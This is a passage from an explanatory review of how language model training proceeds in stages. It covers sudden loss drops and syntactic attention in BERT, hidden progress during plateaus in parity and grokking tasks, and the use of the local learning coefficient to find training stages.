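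The formula returns a point for any curve, even a smooth one, so it can date a break but not establish that one exists. Other researchers have since applied it to individual examples instead of averages.

In BERT, the syntactic attention score jumps as the loss begins to fall steeply. It then levels off while the loss keeps falling, and the BLiMP score starts to rise sharply during this second part of the drop. So the drop includes two changes that are not distinguishable from the shape of the loss curve alone, first in where the heads attend and later in what the model can do.

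Five runs from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models, are consistent with this account. Syntactic attention rises sharply within the first 20,000 steps, but the saved checkpoints are too far apart to show whether attention changes before ability does.

### Penalising and rewarding syntactic attention

To test whether the first event causes the second, the team also intervened in training. They added a term to the loss,

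L = L_masked + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

where L_masked is the ordinary loss on hidden words and the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words. The quantity γ(i, j) is the highest attention that any head pays from i to j, plus the highest from j to i. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds, with the loss on hidden words in nats.

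| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the penalty is applied throughout training, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the sudden rise in BLiMP score appears. When the team shifted the timing of the attention jump, the rise in BLiMP score still came after it. This is good evidence that the sudden improvement in grammar depends on syntactic attention or something closely tied to it. However, the penalised model still scores well above 50% on BLiMP, so it learns some grammar in another way.

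The penalty also affected more than attention between grammatically linked words. These words are often close together, and the penalised model paid less attention to nearby words in general. It might have done worse on BLiMP partly because it lost useful local information unrelated to syntax. Penalising attention to words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would help separate the two effects.

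Rewarding syntactic attention improved the loss early in training but made it much worse later, without a clear gain on BLiMP. In these models, BLiMP scores began their sudden rise before the attention score had levelled off, which suggests that grammatical ability needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention.

A threshold of this kind could explain why syntactic attention showed no correlation with either BLiMP or the loss across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. If all 25 had passed the threshold, further differences in attention might not matter. But the lack of correlation also means that the attention score is of little use for predicting which finished model handles grammar better.

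### A different drop at 6,000 steps

The penalised model's loss also drops, at around step 6,000, well before the drop in ordinary training. For a short time, its loss is lower than that of both the ordinary and the rewarded models. A drop can therefore occur without the expected structure, and removing that structure can make a drop happen earlier.

The team argues that the penalised model is learning an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. To identify it, they tested the model on short passages of various lengths with one word hidden. The model improved suddenly on the longest passages first, then on progressively shorter ones. Its attention was concentrated on a few words, not necessarily close to the hidden one. The strategy may therefore be to use the passage's general subject matter rather than the grammar around the gap, although attention patterns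 are only indirect evidence of this.

After step 6,000, the penalised model's loss declines gradually, even though its performance jumps at different times for passages of different lengths. In ordinary training, all lengths appear to improve together during the main drop, but they might improve one after another too quickly for the saved checkpoints to show it.

If the strategies compete, delaying syntactic attention for a while might help the model learn both. The team tested this by removing the penalty at different times:

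- After 3,000 steps, before the alternative drop, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. The loss at step 100,000 was 0.02 nats lower, a small but statistically significant improvement.
- During the alternative drop, the model ended up worse on every measure than when the team removed the penalty earlier or later.
- Long after the alternative drop, the model never had the usual jump in syntactic attention.

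The benefit of the 3,000-step penalty had disappeared by step 300,000, so early suppression sped up training but did not produce a better final model. The results from longer suppression matter more for interpreting drops, because they show that one strategy can block another.

### Could the metric create the jump?

A common objection to sudden abilities is that they come from the way researchers score them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of L tokens and gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability

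p^L

For a five-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model improves at a constant rate, but its score rises slowly at first and then sharply. Multiple-choice accuracy can have a similar effect, because a question counts as wrong until the model rates the right option above the others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these two types of pass-or-fail scoring accounted for over 92% of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks.

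The objection applies to both measures in the BERT study. A head gets no credit for a word until the parent receives more attention than any other word, and BLiMP gives no credit until the grammatical sentence overtakes the other one. The team therefore repeated the analysis with continuous measures. For attention, they used the weight on the correct word. For BLiMP, they used

p / (p + p̄)

where p is the model's probability for the correct option and p̄ its probability for the incorrect one. Both curves still rose abruptly.

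This reply is stronger for attention than for BLiMP. The BLiMP measure equals 1/(1 + e^(−r)), where r = ln(p/p̄). If r rises steadily from −4 to 4, the measure follows an S-curve from 0.02 to 0.98, so even a continuous measure can make steady progress look somewhat sudden. Plotting r would be a better test of whether the change is sudden.

The objection is much weaker against the drop in the loss. The loss has no threshold, since any increase in the probability of the right word lowers it. Schaeffer and colleagues start with a loss that falls smoothly and show how a score calculated from it can jump, so their argument cannot explain a jump in the loss itself. It also concerns models of different sizes rather than one model during training.

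*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, across training checkpoints, performance on two multiple-choice exams began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. This turning point remained with continuous measures of performance.

### Tests in other models

All three BERT runs used the same architecture, and *Sudden Drops in the Loss* notes that the breaks might disappear with a different architecture or optimiser settings. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found a similar order of events in models that predict the next token. In Pythia, syntactic attention rose suddenly at about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP scores rose afterwards. The token-loss difference improved most later, between 1 and 2 billion tokens.

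Aoyama and Wilcox also repeated the penalty experiment in two-layer models. A stronger penalty led to a lower BLiMP score, as the BERT results would predict. This replicates the link between attention and grammar, but the study did not test whether a drop in the loss accompanied it. In their two-layer models, BLiMP scores had also risen considerably before syntactic attention appeared, then paused and rose again, so only the second rise fits the account.

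The drop also depends on the amount of training data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained a four-layer BERT with five seeds on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. The drop and syntactic attention appeared only when there were enough sequences. With few, the model soon began to memorise them. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so extra passes through a small dataset could not replace new text. Syntactic attention also emerged when the team varied the learning rate from half to four times its usual value, so a badly chosen learning rate is an unlikely cause.

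In ordinary training, the model keeps seeing new text, so time and data increase together. Catteau and colleagues suggest that a drop may partly mark the point where the model has seen enough data to learn a pattern. They support this with a simplified attention model that starts near a saddle point. If C measures how sharply the loss curves downward there, then in certain limits

training time ≈ ln(√D/η) / C

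sequences needed per dimension ≈ s / C

where D is the dimension of the token vectors, η the size of the initial weights and s the strength of a penalty on large weights. A pattern with a larger C takes both less time and less data to learn. This does not show that the same quantity controls the drop in BERT, but it offers an explanation that does not depend on optimisation alone.

BERT's drop could also come from learning to use word order, a more basic skill than syntax. Without vectors that mark each token's position, BERT treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. *DecBERT* (Luo, Xi and colleagues, 2022) found that removing these vectors raised the final loss from about 1.5 to 5.9 nats. Still without the vectors, but with the first two layers reading in only one direction, which reveals word order, the loss was back to about 1.5. Heads can hardly follow grammar without knowing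 word order, so learning to use positions might make syntactic attention possible and account for part of the drop. The BERT experiments do not separate learning to use positions from learning syntactic attention.

Like induction circuits, grammatical circuits can change after the ability they support has appeared. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". Ten models with 410 million parameters went from under 2% accuracy at step 512 to a median of 96.9% at step 2,000. The early figure was so low partly because the models always preferred the singular, and the test gave credit only when both forms were right. In a model with a billion parameters, two heads initially carried the information about grammatical number, but a different head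 later took over while accuracy stayed high.

Three seeds are also too few to show how consistent the BERT result is. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes 80 runs of a small model that could learn either a grammatical rule for forming questions or a simpler rule based on word order. The runs clustered near 100% or 0% accuracy, depending on which rule they learned. If one BERT run in ten similarly learned a different solution, there would be a 73% chance that none of three runs did. The timing may also vary. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models with ten seeds per size and found that abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the relevant attention patterns, but at random points in training.

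## What changes inside a network while its loss is flat

In BERT, syntactic attention rose just as the loss began to fall steeply. But on some small artificial tasks, useful attention patterns and intermediate results develop while the loss is still flat. A drop might therefore mark when a circuit starts to reduce the loss rather than when it forms.

### Attention that improves before the loss

Gopalani and Hu trained small transformers, mostly with one or two layers, on tasks such as adding numbers and reordering lists. In their main task, the model reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16 and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). For an input beginning 5, 9, 12, 3, the correct output begins 5, 14, 4, 15. The model has a single linear attention head and sees new sequences at every step, so it cannot lower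 the loss by memorising them.

During the plateau, the model copies the first number correctly but gets most of the sums wrong. It also repeats itself, and after about 50 training steps, around 80% of its outputs are the same as the next one. The internal vectors at different output positions become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that they point in the same direction). Neither the repetition nor the near-parallel vectors appear in an untrained model, so both develop early in training. Repetition seems easy to learn, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when the task was to repeat the first number 16 times.

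To follow the attention, Gopalani and Hu measured how much of it goes to the inputs that each output depends on:

progress = Σ_relevant |aᵢⱼ| / Σ_all |aᵢⱼ|

The score needs absolute values because linear attention can be negative. Evenly spread attention would score below 0.1. Over training, the score rises gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, it rises noticeably while the loss barely moves, and the repetition starts to fade.

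Better attention does not immediately lower the loss much, partly because knowing one number in a pair barely helps the model predict the pair's sum. A model that knows neither number has a loss of 2.83 nats on the sum. Knowing one lowers this only to 2.77 nats, because the other can still have any of 16 values. To do much better, the model needs both numbers and a way to add them.

### Strengthening and weakening attention

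Gopalani and Hu also multiplied the attention to the relevant inputs by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and when they applied it from the start, the similarity between vectors peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau.

They then gave new networks some of the final weights from an earlier run and trained the rest from scratch. Networks given the final embeddings (the vectors that encode the input tokens) and attention weights learned quickly, without a significant plateau. The plateau remained in networks given the final MLP, or the final embeddings and output layer. Learning where to attend is therefore the main bottleneck in this task. Other bottlenecks are possible, since supplying the copying part also shortened the plateau in Singh and colleagues' character task.

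Gopalani and Hu also checked language models for repeated tokens and similar internal vectors. They gave 100 exam questions to four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had each model generate eight tokens per question. The similarity between the models' internal vectors rose from 0.4–0.65 before training to over 0.9 within a few steps, and many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These checks don't show whether attention also improves before the loss drops in language models.

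*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tested the role of attention in Pythia more directly. For tasks such as continuing a repeated string, the researchers found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the checkpoint just before it. They then ran the earlier model with the later model's attention patterns in up to 16 heads. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had most of what it needed apart from those attention patterns.

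The result somewhat favours attention because the researchers picked the 16 heads with the largest effect on the same prompt. It also shows no sign of the slow progress that Gopalani and Hu saw. The attention patterns and the ability appeared between the same two checkpoints, but checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, so there could have been a shorter delay.

### Intermediate results that appear before the drop

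Attention shows where a model gets its information, but not what it computes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks and looked inside them for the intermediate results of standard algorithms. The tasks included binary addition and multiplication, finding the shortest path through a graph, and finding the run of numbers with the largest sum. They did 18,544 training runs, never showing a model the same example twice. In six of the tasks, the loss had a clear slow phase and fast phase, both within single runs and when comparing models trained with different amounts of computation.

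To find out what a model has computed, Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a value from the model's internal vectors. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and compared it with a probe of an untrained model. When the task was adding numbers, for example, they probed for the carry. When it was breadth-first search, which visits the points of a network in order of distance, they probed for the queue of points still to explore.

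The probes could decode some of these values before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call these values quiet features, and they call the ones that appear during or after the drop loud features. The quiet features included the carries for the early digits.

In binary addition, a model can learn part of what it needs without predicting any better. Each output bit except the last depends on two input bits and a carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the model has only two of these three values, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss stays at 0.69 nats. Naidu and colleagues suggest that needing all three at once may explain why the loss stays flat for a while.

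### Does the network need these features?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Naidu and colleagues therefore removed features from the internal vectors. If a probe reads a feature from a vector x by computing w·x + b, they replaced x with

x* = x − ((w·x + b)/|w|²) · w

This is the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided. The table shows how far accuracy on addition fell, in percentage points, beyond the drop from removing a random direction.

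| Feature removed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 41.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 |
| Next bit of the first number | 0.0 | 92.7 | 6.4 |

Removing the queue in breadth-first search lowered performance by 43.6 points, and removing the carry in multiplication lowered it by 20.3. The carry results are the most relevant to the plateau because the study also lists the next input bit among the loud features. The uneven results for that bit could mean that some models store it in more than one place.

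These ablations show that trained models need the features, but not that the features had any effect during the plateau. In the 2025 version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues report a loss before ablation of less than a billionth of a nat for addition, so those models had already solved the task. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, perhaps because the model had begun to represent them differently. The finished model may therefore not use the same representation of the carry that a probe finds on the plateau.

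Removing a feature at every checkpoint can show when a model starts to use it. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* did this for the part of a model's internal vectors that tracks the number of characters, which helps the model predict line breaks. Removing this part had no effect early in training, but worsened the loss more and more as the part's structure developed.

This test would be less useful on the plateau in the addition task, because a model that is already guessing cannot do much worse. A more informative test would be to suppress the carry during the plateau, continue training, and see whether the drop is delayed.

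### Progress on parity

Researchers had found hidden progress in simpler networks before these transformer studies. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, where the input is n random values of +1 or −1 and the network has to learn which k of them are multiplied to give the answer. Choosing all but one of the right inputs gives answers no more accurate than random guessing. In most of their networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

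This looks like a blind search that eventually gets lucky, but several results count against that:

- In a million runs, no network succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search would sometimes find the answer almost immediately.
- Networks with the same starting weights took similar amounts of time even when they trained on different examples.
- The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually during the plateau.

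Barak and colleagues explain the progress by showing that the gradient can favour the relevant inputs from the start. For a simple neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gradients for relevant and irrelevant inputs differ by an amount on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2). This is about 0.02 for n = 50 and k = 3, which is small but enough to build on over many steps.

They also analysed an idealised network that splits the inputs into k groups, each with one relevant input. It computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. If all the weights start at 1, only the weights w on the relevant inputs change, at the rate

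dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 3, this gives w = 1/(1 − t). With 100 inputs in each group, the relevant input has to outweigh 99 others, whose sum typically has a magnitude of about 10. The equations give the following error rates.

| Time | Weight on each relevant input | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

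Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled but the error has hardly changed. Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups get larger, networks of this type spend nearly all of training with an error of at least 49%. As in the theory that explains plateaus as saddle points, each weight speeds up the growth of the others.

The plateau is not unavoidable, however. In wide networks with a polynomial activation function, the error fell steadily from the start.

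### Grokking and the collapse in test loss

The best-known example of hidden progress is grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early but starts to solve new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

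By examining the weights, they worked out how the finished model adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k, called the key frequencies. When c is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1, while for other answers they partly cancel out.

Nanda and colleagues used this to define two progress measures. The restricted loss is the model's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the circular method improves. The excluded loss is the model's loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the model comes to depend on them.

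| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit therefore develops well before the sharp drop in test loss. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the general method on new examples. Weight decay gradually removes the memorised solution because the general method needs smaller weights.

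This event differs from the drops in training loss discussed so far because the training loss is already low, and the loss on examples the model has never trained on falls sharply. Gopalani and Hu, Naidu and colleagues, and Barak and colleagues in most of their experiments trained models on new examples throughout, so those models had no memorised solution to clear away. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough training data, the gap between the two losses disappeared and both dropped sharply together. Clearing away memorisation is unlikely to explain such a drop.

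Grokking can occur without a neural network or gradient descent. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) found this on modular arithmetic in *Emergence in non-neural models*.

The progress measures are also easier to use in hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five key frequencies first, and still could not predict when the test loss would fall.

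### When does a circuit count as formed?

The parts of a circuit therefore begin to form no later than the start of a drop, and may begin earlier. Two models with the same flat loss could be at very different stages, with one much closer to a drop than the other.

One reply is that a circuit counts as formed only when its parts work together. A carry doesn't help until the model combines it with both input bits, so a carry alone is not yet a circuit. The Pythia experiments fit this view, because continuing a repeated string required both a previous-token head and a copying head. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* likewise linked a loss drop in a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task to two heads that jointly learned which inputs determine one of the outputs.

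The reply fits the usual definition of a circuit, but it makes the link between drops and circuits less informative. Where only a complete circuit can lower the loss, the drop and the circuit's formation then have to coincide, so their timing can't be used to infer how long the parts took to develop or which one came last.

The reply also works less well for modular addition. During circuit formation, the restricted loss falls and the model increasingly relies on the key frequencies for its training examples, so the parts already work together to some extent. The benefit on new examples comes later because the memorised solution interferes.

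The delay between a mechanism starting to work and the loss falling is probably shorter for induction heads than for addition or parity. A head that puts only 20% of its attention on the right token can already make that token somewhat more likely, and on ordinary text even a small improvement lowers the loss. This is consistent with the rise in prefix-matching scores during the induction bump. The previous-token head could still have formed earlier, as it did in Hoogland and colleagues' model, so the bump is better evidence of when copying began to work than of when the first part of the circuit appeared.

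## Stages of training found from the shape of the loss landscape

Nanda and colleagues could track a circuit's development during a plateau only because they had first worked out how the finished network adds numbers. Hoogland and colleagues tried to find the stages of training without knowing in advance what the network would learn. At many checkpoints, they estimated how much the weights could change without raising the loss, and looked for points where this estimate levelled off.

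### The local learning coefficient

Take a minimum of the loss and all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε gets smaller, the volume V(ε) of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerated loss multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so for very small ε

λ = −log₂(V(ε/2) / V(ε))

With a single weight w, the volume is just the length of an interval.

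| Loss near the minimum | Length of the interval | Length left after halving ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 71% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 84% | 1/4 |
| No effect of w | Unlimited by ε | 100% | 0 |

A steeper loss can have the same coefficient. A loss of 100w² gives an interval a tenth as long as w² does, but halving ε still leaves 71% of the interval, so λ is again 1/2.

The coefficients of independent weights add up, and a model with d weights can have a coefficient λ of at most d/2. Neural networks are usually well below this limit because some weights hardly matter and changes in others can cancel out. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two weights, λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A lower coefficient means that the weights can vary more without raising the loss much, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

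### Estimating it by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues instead start at a checkpoint and take many small steps, each combining the gradient, a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise. Apart from the pull, this procedure should visit weight settings with a probability proportional to e^(−t·loss), where t is a constant that the researchers choose. The estimate is

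λ̂ = t · (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

This works because, under that distribution, t·w² averages exactly 1/2 and t·w⁴ averages exactly 1/4, the same values as in the table.

Training the two-layer language model took about 6 GPU hours, and the sampling used to estimate its coefficient at all the checkpoints took about 200.

### Why a plateau might separate two stages

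The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings produce the same output. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives every weight setting a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, the most probable region is approximately the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss at its minimum. Suppose solution A has a loss of 2.00 and a coefficient of 10, while solution B has a loss of 1.99 and a coefficient of 20. B's better fit is worth 0.01n, and its extra complexity costs 10 ln n. The two balance at about 9,100 examples. Below that number A is more probable, and above it B soon becomes overwhelmingly more probable, although the data have only increased steadily.

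By analogy, Hoogland and colleagues treat a plateau in the coefficient as a pause near one solution. They smooth the curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time, and place a boundary wherever the slope is zero or nearly zero. The boundaries therefore depend on the smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints, the time axis and how close to zero the slope must be. Boundaries at a peak or trough in the coefficient are more reliable than those where its change only slows, because a peak or trough has zero slope on any time axis.

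### Five stages in a small language model

The language model has 3.4 million parameters in two attention-only layers and trained for 50,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens.

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts using word order |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads start turning into previous-token heads |
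| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | These heads get stronger, and two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

At the end of LM1, the model comes within 0.3 nats of the best prediction possible from the current token alone. Removing the vectors that mark each token's position barely affects the loss until step 900, but raises it after that. The token-loss difference improves in LM4, when the induction heads complete the circuit.

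The induction circuit forms over several stages. In LM2, the keys of the heads that later become induction heads start to draw on the output of the heads that later become previous-token heads, before attention patterns or predictions measurably change. The previous-token scores then rise during LM3 and LM4. As in the addition and parity tasks, part of the mechanism develops before it has a visible effect.

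This run also reduces the doubt about warm-up in the 2022 study, because its learning rate was constant from the start and the induction heads still formed after roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, similar to the small models of Olsson and colleagues. However, that is about six times as many updates as the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives for this batch and context size.

### Five stages of in-context regression

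The second model has about 52,000 parameters and two layers with MLPs. Its task is to infer a linear rule from examples, as in the linear-attention model of Zhang, Singh and colleagues, but with noise and at most eight pairs per sequence.

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts values near zero, the average answer |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
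| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights in the final normalisation step shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found |

During LR3 and LR4, the model keeps improving on typical sequences but gets worse on unusually large inputs. Its internal structure also changes, but Hoogland and colleagues do not identify a new circuit in either stage.

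In both settings, five runs with different random seeds gave similar stages, although in three of the language-model runs LM5 split into two further stages.

### What the loss shows, and when the coefficient falls

In the regression model, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, while those at steps 126,000 and 320,000 are not. Ordinary measures of curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries. The language model's boundaries are not clearly visible in its loss, although a noticeable bump follows LM3.

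The coefficient falls during LM3, just before that bump. Hoogland and colleagues saw the same sequence in a one-layer model, and ordinary one-layer models cannot easily form induction heads, so the sequence is not reliable evidence of an induction circuit. The one-layer model's coefficient fell between steps 400 and 900, and a bump in the loss followed. At about step 900, the model started to use word order and to predict common token sequences, so those skills are a more likely reason for its bump.

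The coefficient also falls markedly in LR3 and LR4. One likely reason is that when a normalisation weight is zero, the weights that depend on it have no effect and can vary freely. Strictly, this applies only if the normalisation weight is exactly zero, and it may not explain the whole fall. The fall in LM3 has not yet been explained.

These falls in complexity are hard for existing theories to explain. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a network becomes more complex at each step. Bayesian learning favours the simpler of two solutions with the same loss, which would explain a move to the simpler one, but that preference should also have prevented it from settling on the more complex one first.

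The preprint's title states that the landscape "drives" stagewise development. The version published in 2025 replaces "drives" with "and", which fits the evidence better because Hoogland and colleagues measured changes that happen together and left the causal question to future work.

### Changing the data to change the circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, went further and intervened in training. They used the same two-layer architecture and a measure called susceptibility, which estimates how a component would respond if a particular token counted slightly more in the training data. For a head C and a token x in its context, it is

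χ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of C vary, ℓₓ is the loss on that token, and L is the overall loss. The covariance is over weights sampled around a trained model. Giving x more weight makes the settings that predict x badly less probable. If φ also tends to be high in those settings, its average falls, and the susceptibility is negative.

Wang and Murfet ran a principal component analysis on each token's 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The second component accounts for only 2.2% of the variation, but it separates tokens that complete a repeated pair from most others. In a biology abstract, for example, it picks out rare technical terms from their second appearance onwards.

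They then retrained the model, weighting each token's loss according to its score on this component. Tokens scoring below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting, those above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight. They trained four models for each setting. The last column of the table gives the variation due to the second component in one model per setting, which roughly indicates how distinctly the model treats repeated pairs.

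| Weight on strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely prevented | 1.0% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 3.0% |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher prefix-matching scores | 2.9% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher scores; often three heads | 2.2% |

This is causal evidence that the selected tokens affect whether and when the circuit forms. The result is consistent with the HAPAX experiment, which selected tokens by a much simpler rule. Unlike the HAPAX experiment, this one had no control with random tokens. The intervention was also not perfectly targeted, since removing the induction tokens changed how the heads responded to word endings and numbers.

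Wang and Murfet compared the loss on ordinary, unweighted text for one model per setting. The model trained with normal weights had the lowest loss, and the one trained with a weight of 0 had the highest. The curves for weights of 0 and 2 separated from the normal curve at about when the induction circuit usually forms, and the curve for a weight of 4 separated earlier. This timing fits the idea that the circuit contributes to the drop. But the comparison cannot isolate the circuit's contribution, because a model not trained to predict repeated pairs would have a higher loss on them whatever mechanism it lacked. The comparison also shows that forming the circuit sooner does not give a lower loss overall.

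### Does the coefficient influence which solution wins?

The induction experiment changed the data, not the local learning coefficient itself. A second experiment by Wang and Murfet comes closer to testing the theory. They trained small transformers to decide whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of both symbols but in the wrong order, so a model could classify every training example correctly just by counting. A model that counts gets the omitted sequences wrong, which distinguishes it from a model that checks nesting.

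Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should raise the coefficient of one solution more than the other's. They added sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses, which both solutions reject. As predicted, this raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and hardly changed that of the counting solution. Across 100 retrained models, average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell from 31% to 0.4%, so nearly all the models had learned to count.

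Another set of examples was meant to make counting more complex, but it lowered the coefficients of both solutions, especially nesting's. Accuracy still rose to 50%, which fits the change in the relative coefficients but not the intended mechanism. The experiment is good evidence that the coefficient helps predict which solution training will find, but it does not show that changes in the coefficient cause the stages within a run.

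### Doubts about the measurements

The theory is about Bayesian learning, and Wang and Murfet describe its link to gradient descent as a hypothesis. The sampling also has practical problems.

- **The sampler can be wrong without warning.** Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on linear networks whose true coefficients are known. The method used for the language model was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs also diverged. In a small transformer, it could return plausible but inaccurate values. A version that adapts its step size to each weight was more reliable, but there is no general proof that any of these samplers converges in such landscapes.
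- **Checkpoints are rarely at a minimum.** Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a straight slope the usual estimate equals −t²h²|g|², where g is the gradient and h the distance the pull allows. A true coefficient cannot be negative. Some of the movement in a training curve, perhaps including the fall in LM3, could therefore come from a changing slope. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates with a strong enough pull, but a stable estimate can still be biased.
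- **The interpretations came after the boundaries.** Hoogland and colleagues first divided training into stages and then searched for changes that matched. With enough measures, something is likely to change in any long stretch of training.

Most of this evidence also comes from very small models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied patterning to reduce a bias in a 9-billion-parameter model that scores chatbot answers. Accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on questions where the better-formatted answer was wrong, and fell from 88% to 74% where it was right. However, the study did not track circuits or drops in the loss.

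The most direct test in a larger language model gives only partial support. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B to study how the model matches brackets. They identified 26 heads and MLPs that do the task, then measured the loss landscape around every component. Standard sampling moved the weights by several times their usual size and changed the model's predictions, so they limited their measurements to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

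Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in the effect of ablating it (median correlation 0.51), though largely because both followed a trend shared by the whole model. A second measure, closer to the local learning coefficient, counts how many directions the loss constrains. Its correlation with the ablation effect was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component can become more important along directions that the loss already constrains, which raises the curvature but not the count. In this model, at least, the count would be a poor way to detect the growth of an existing circuit.

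## Sudden changes hidden inside smooth loss curves

After the induction bump, a language model's loss usually declines smoothly for the rest of training. If training is nevertheless a series of sudden changes, the average loss must hide nearly all of them.

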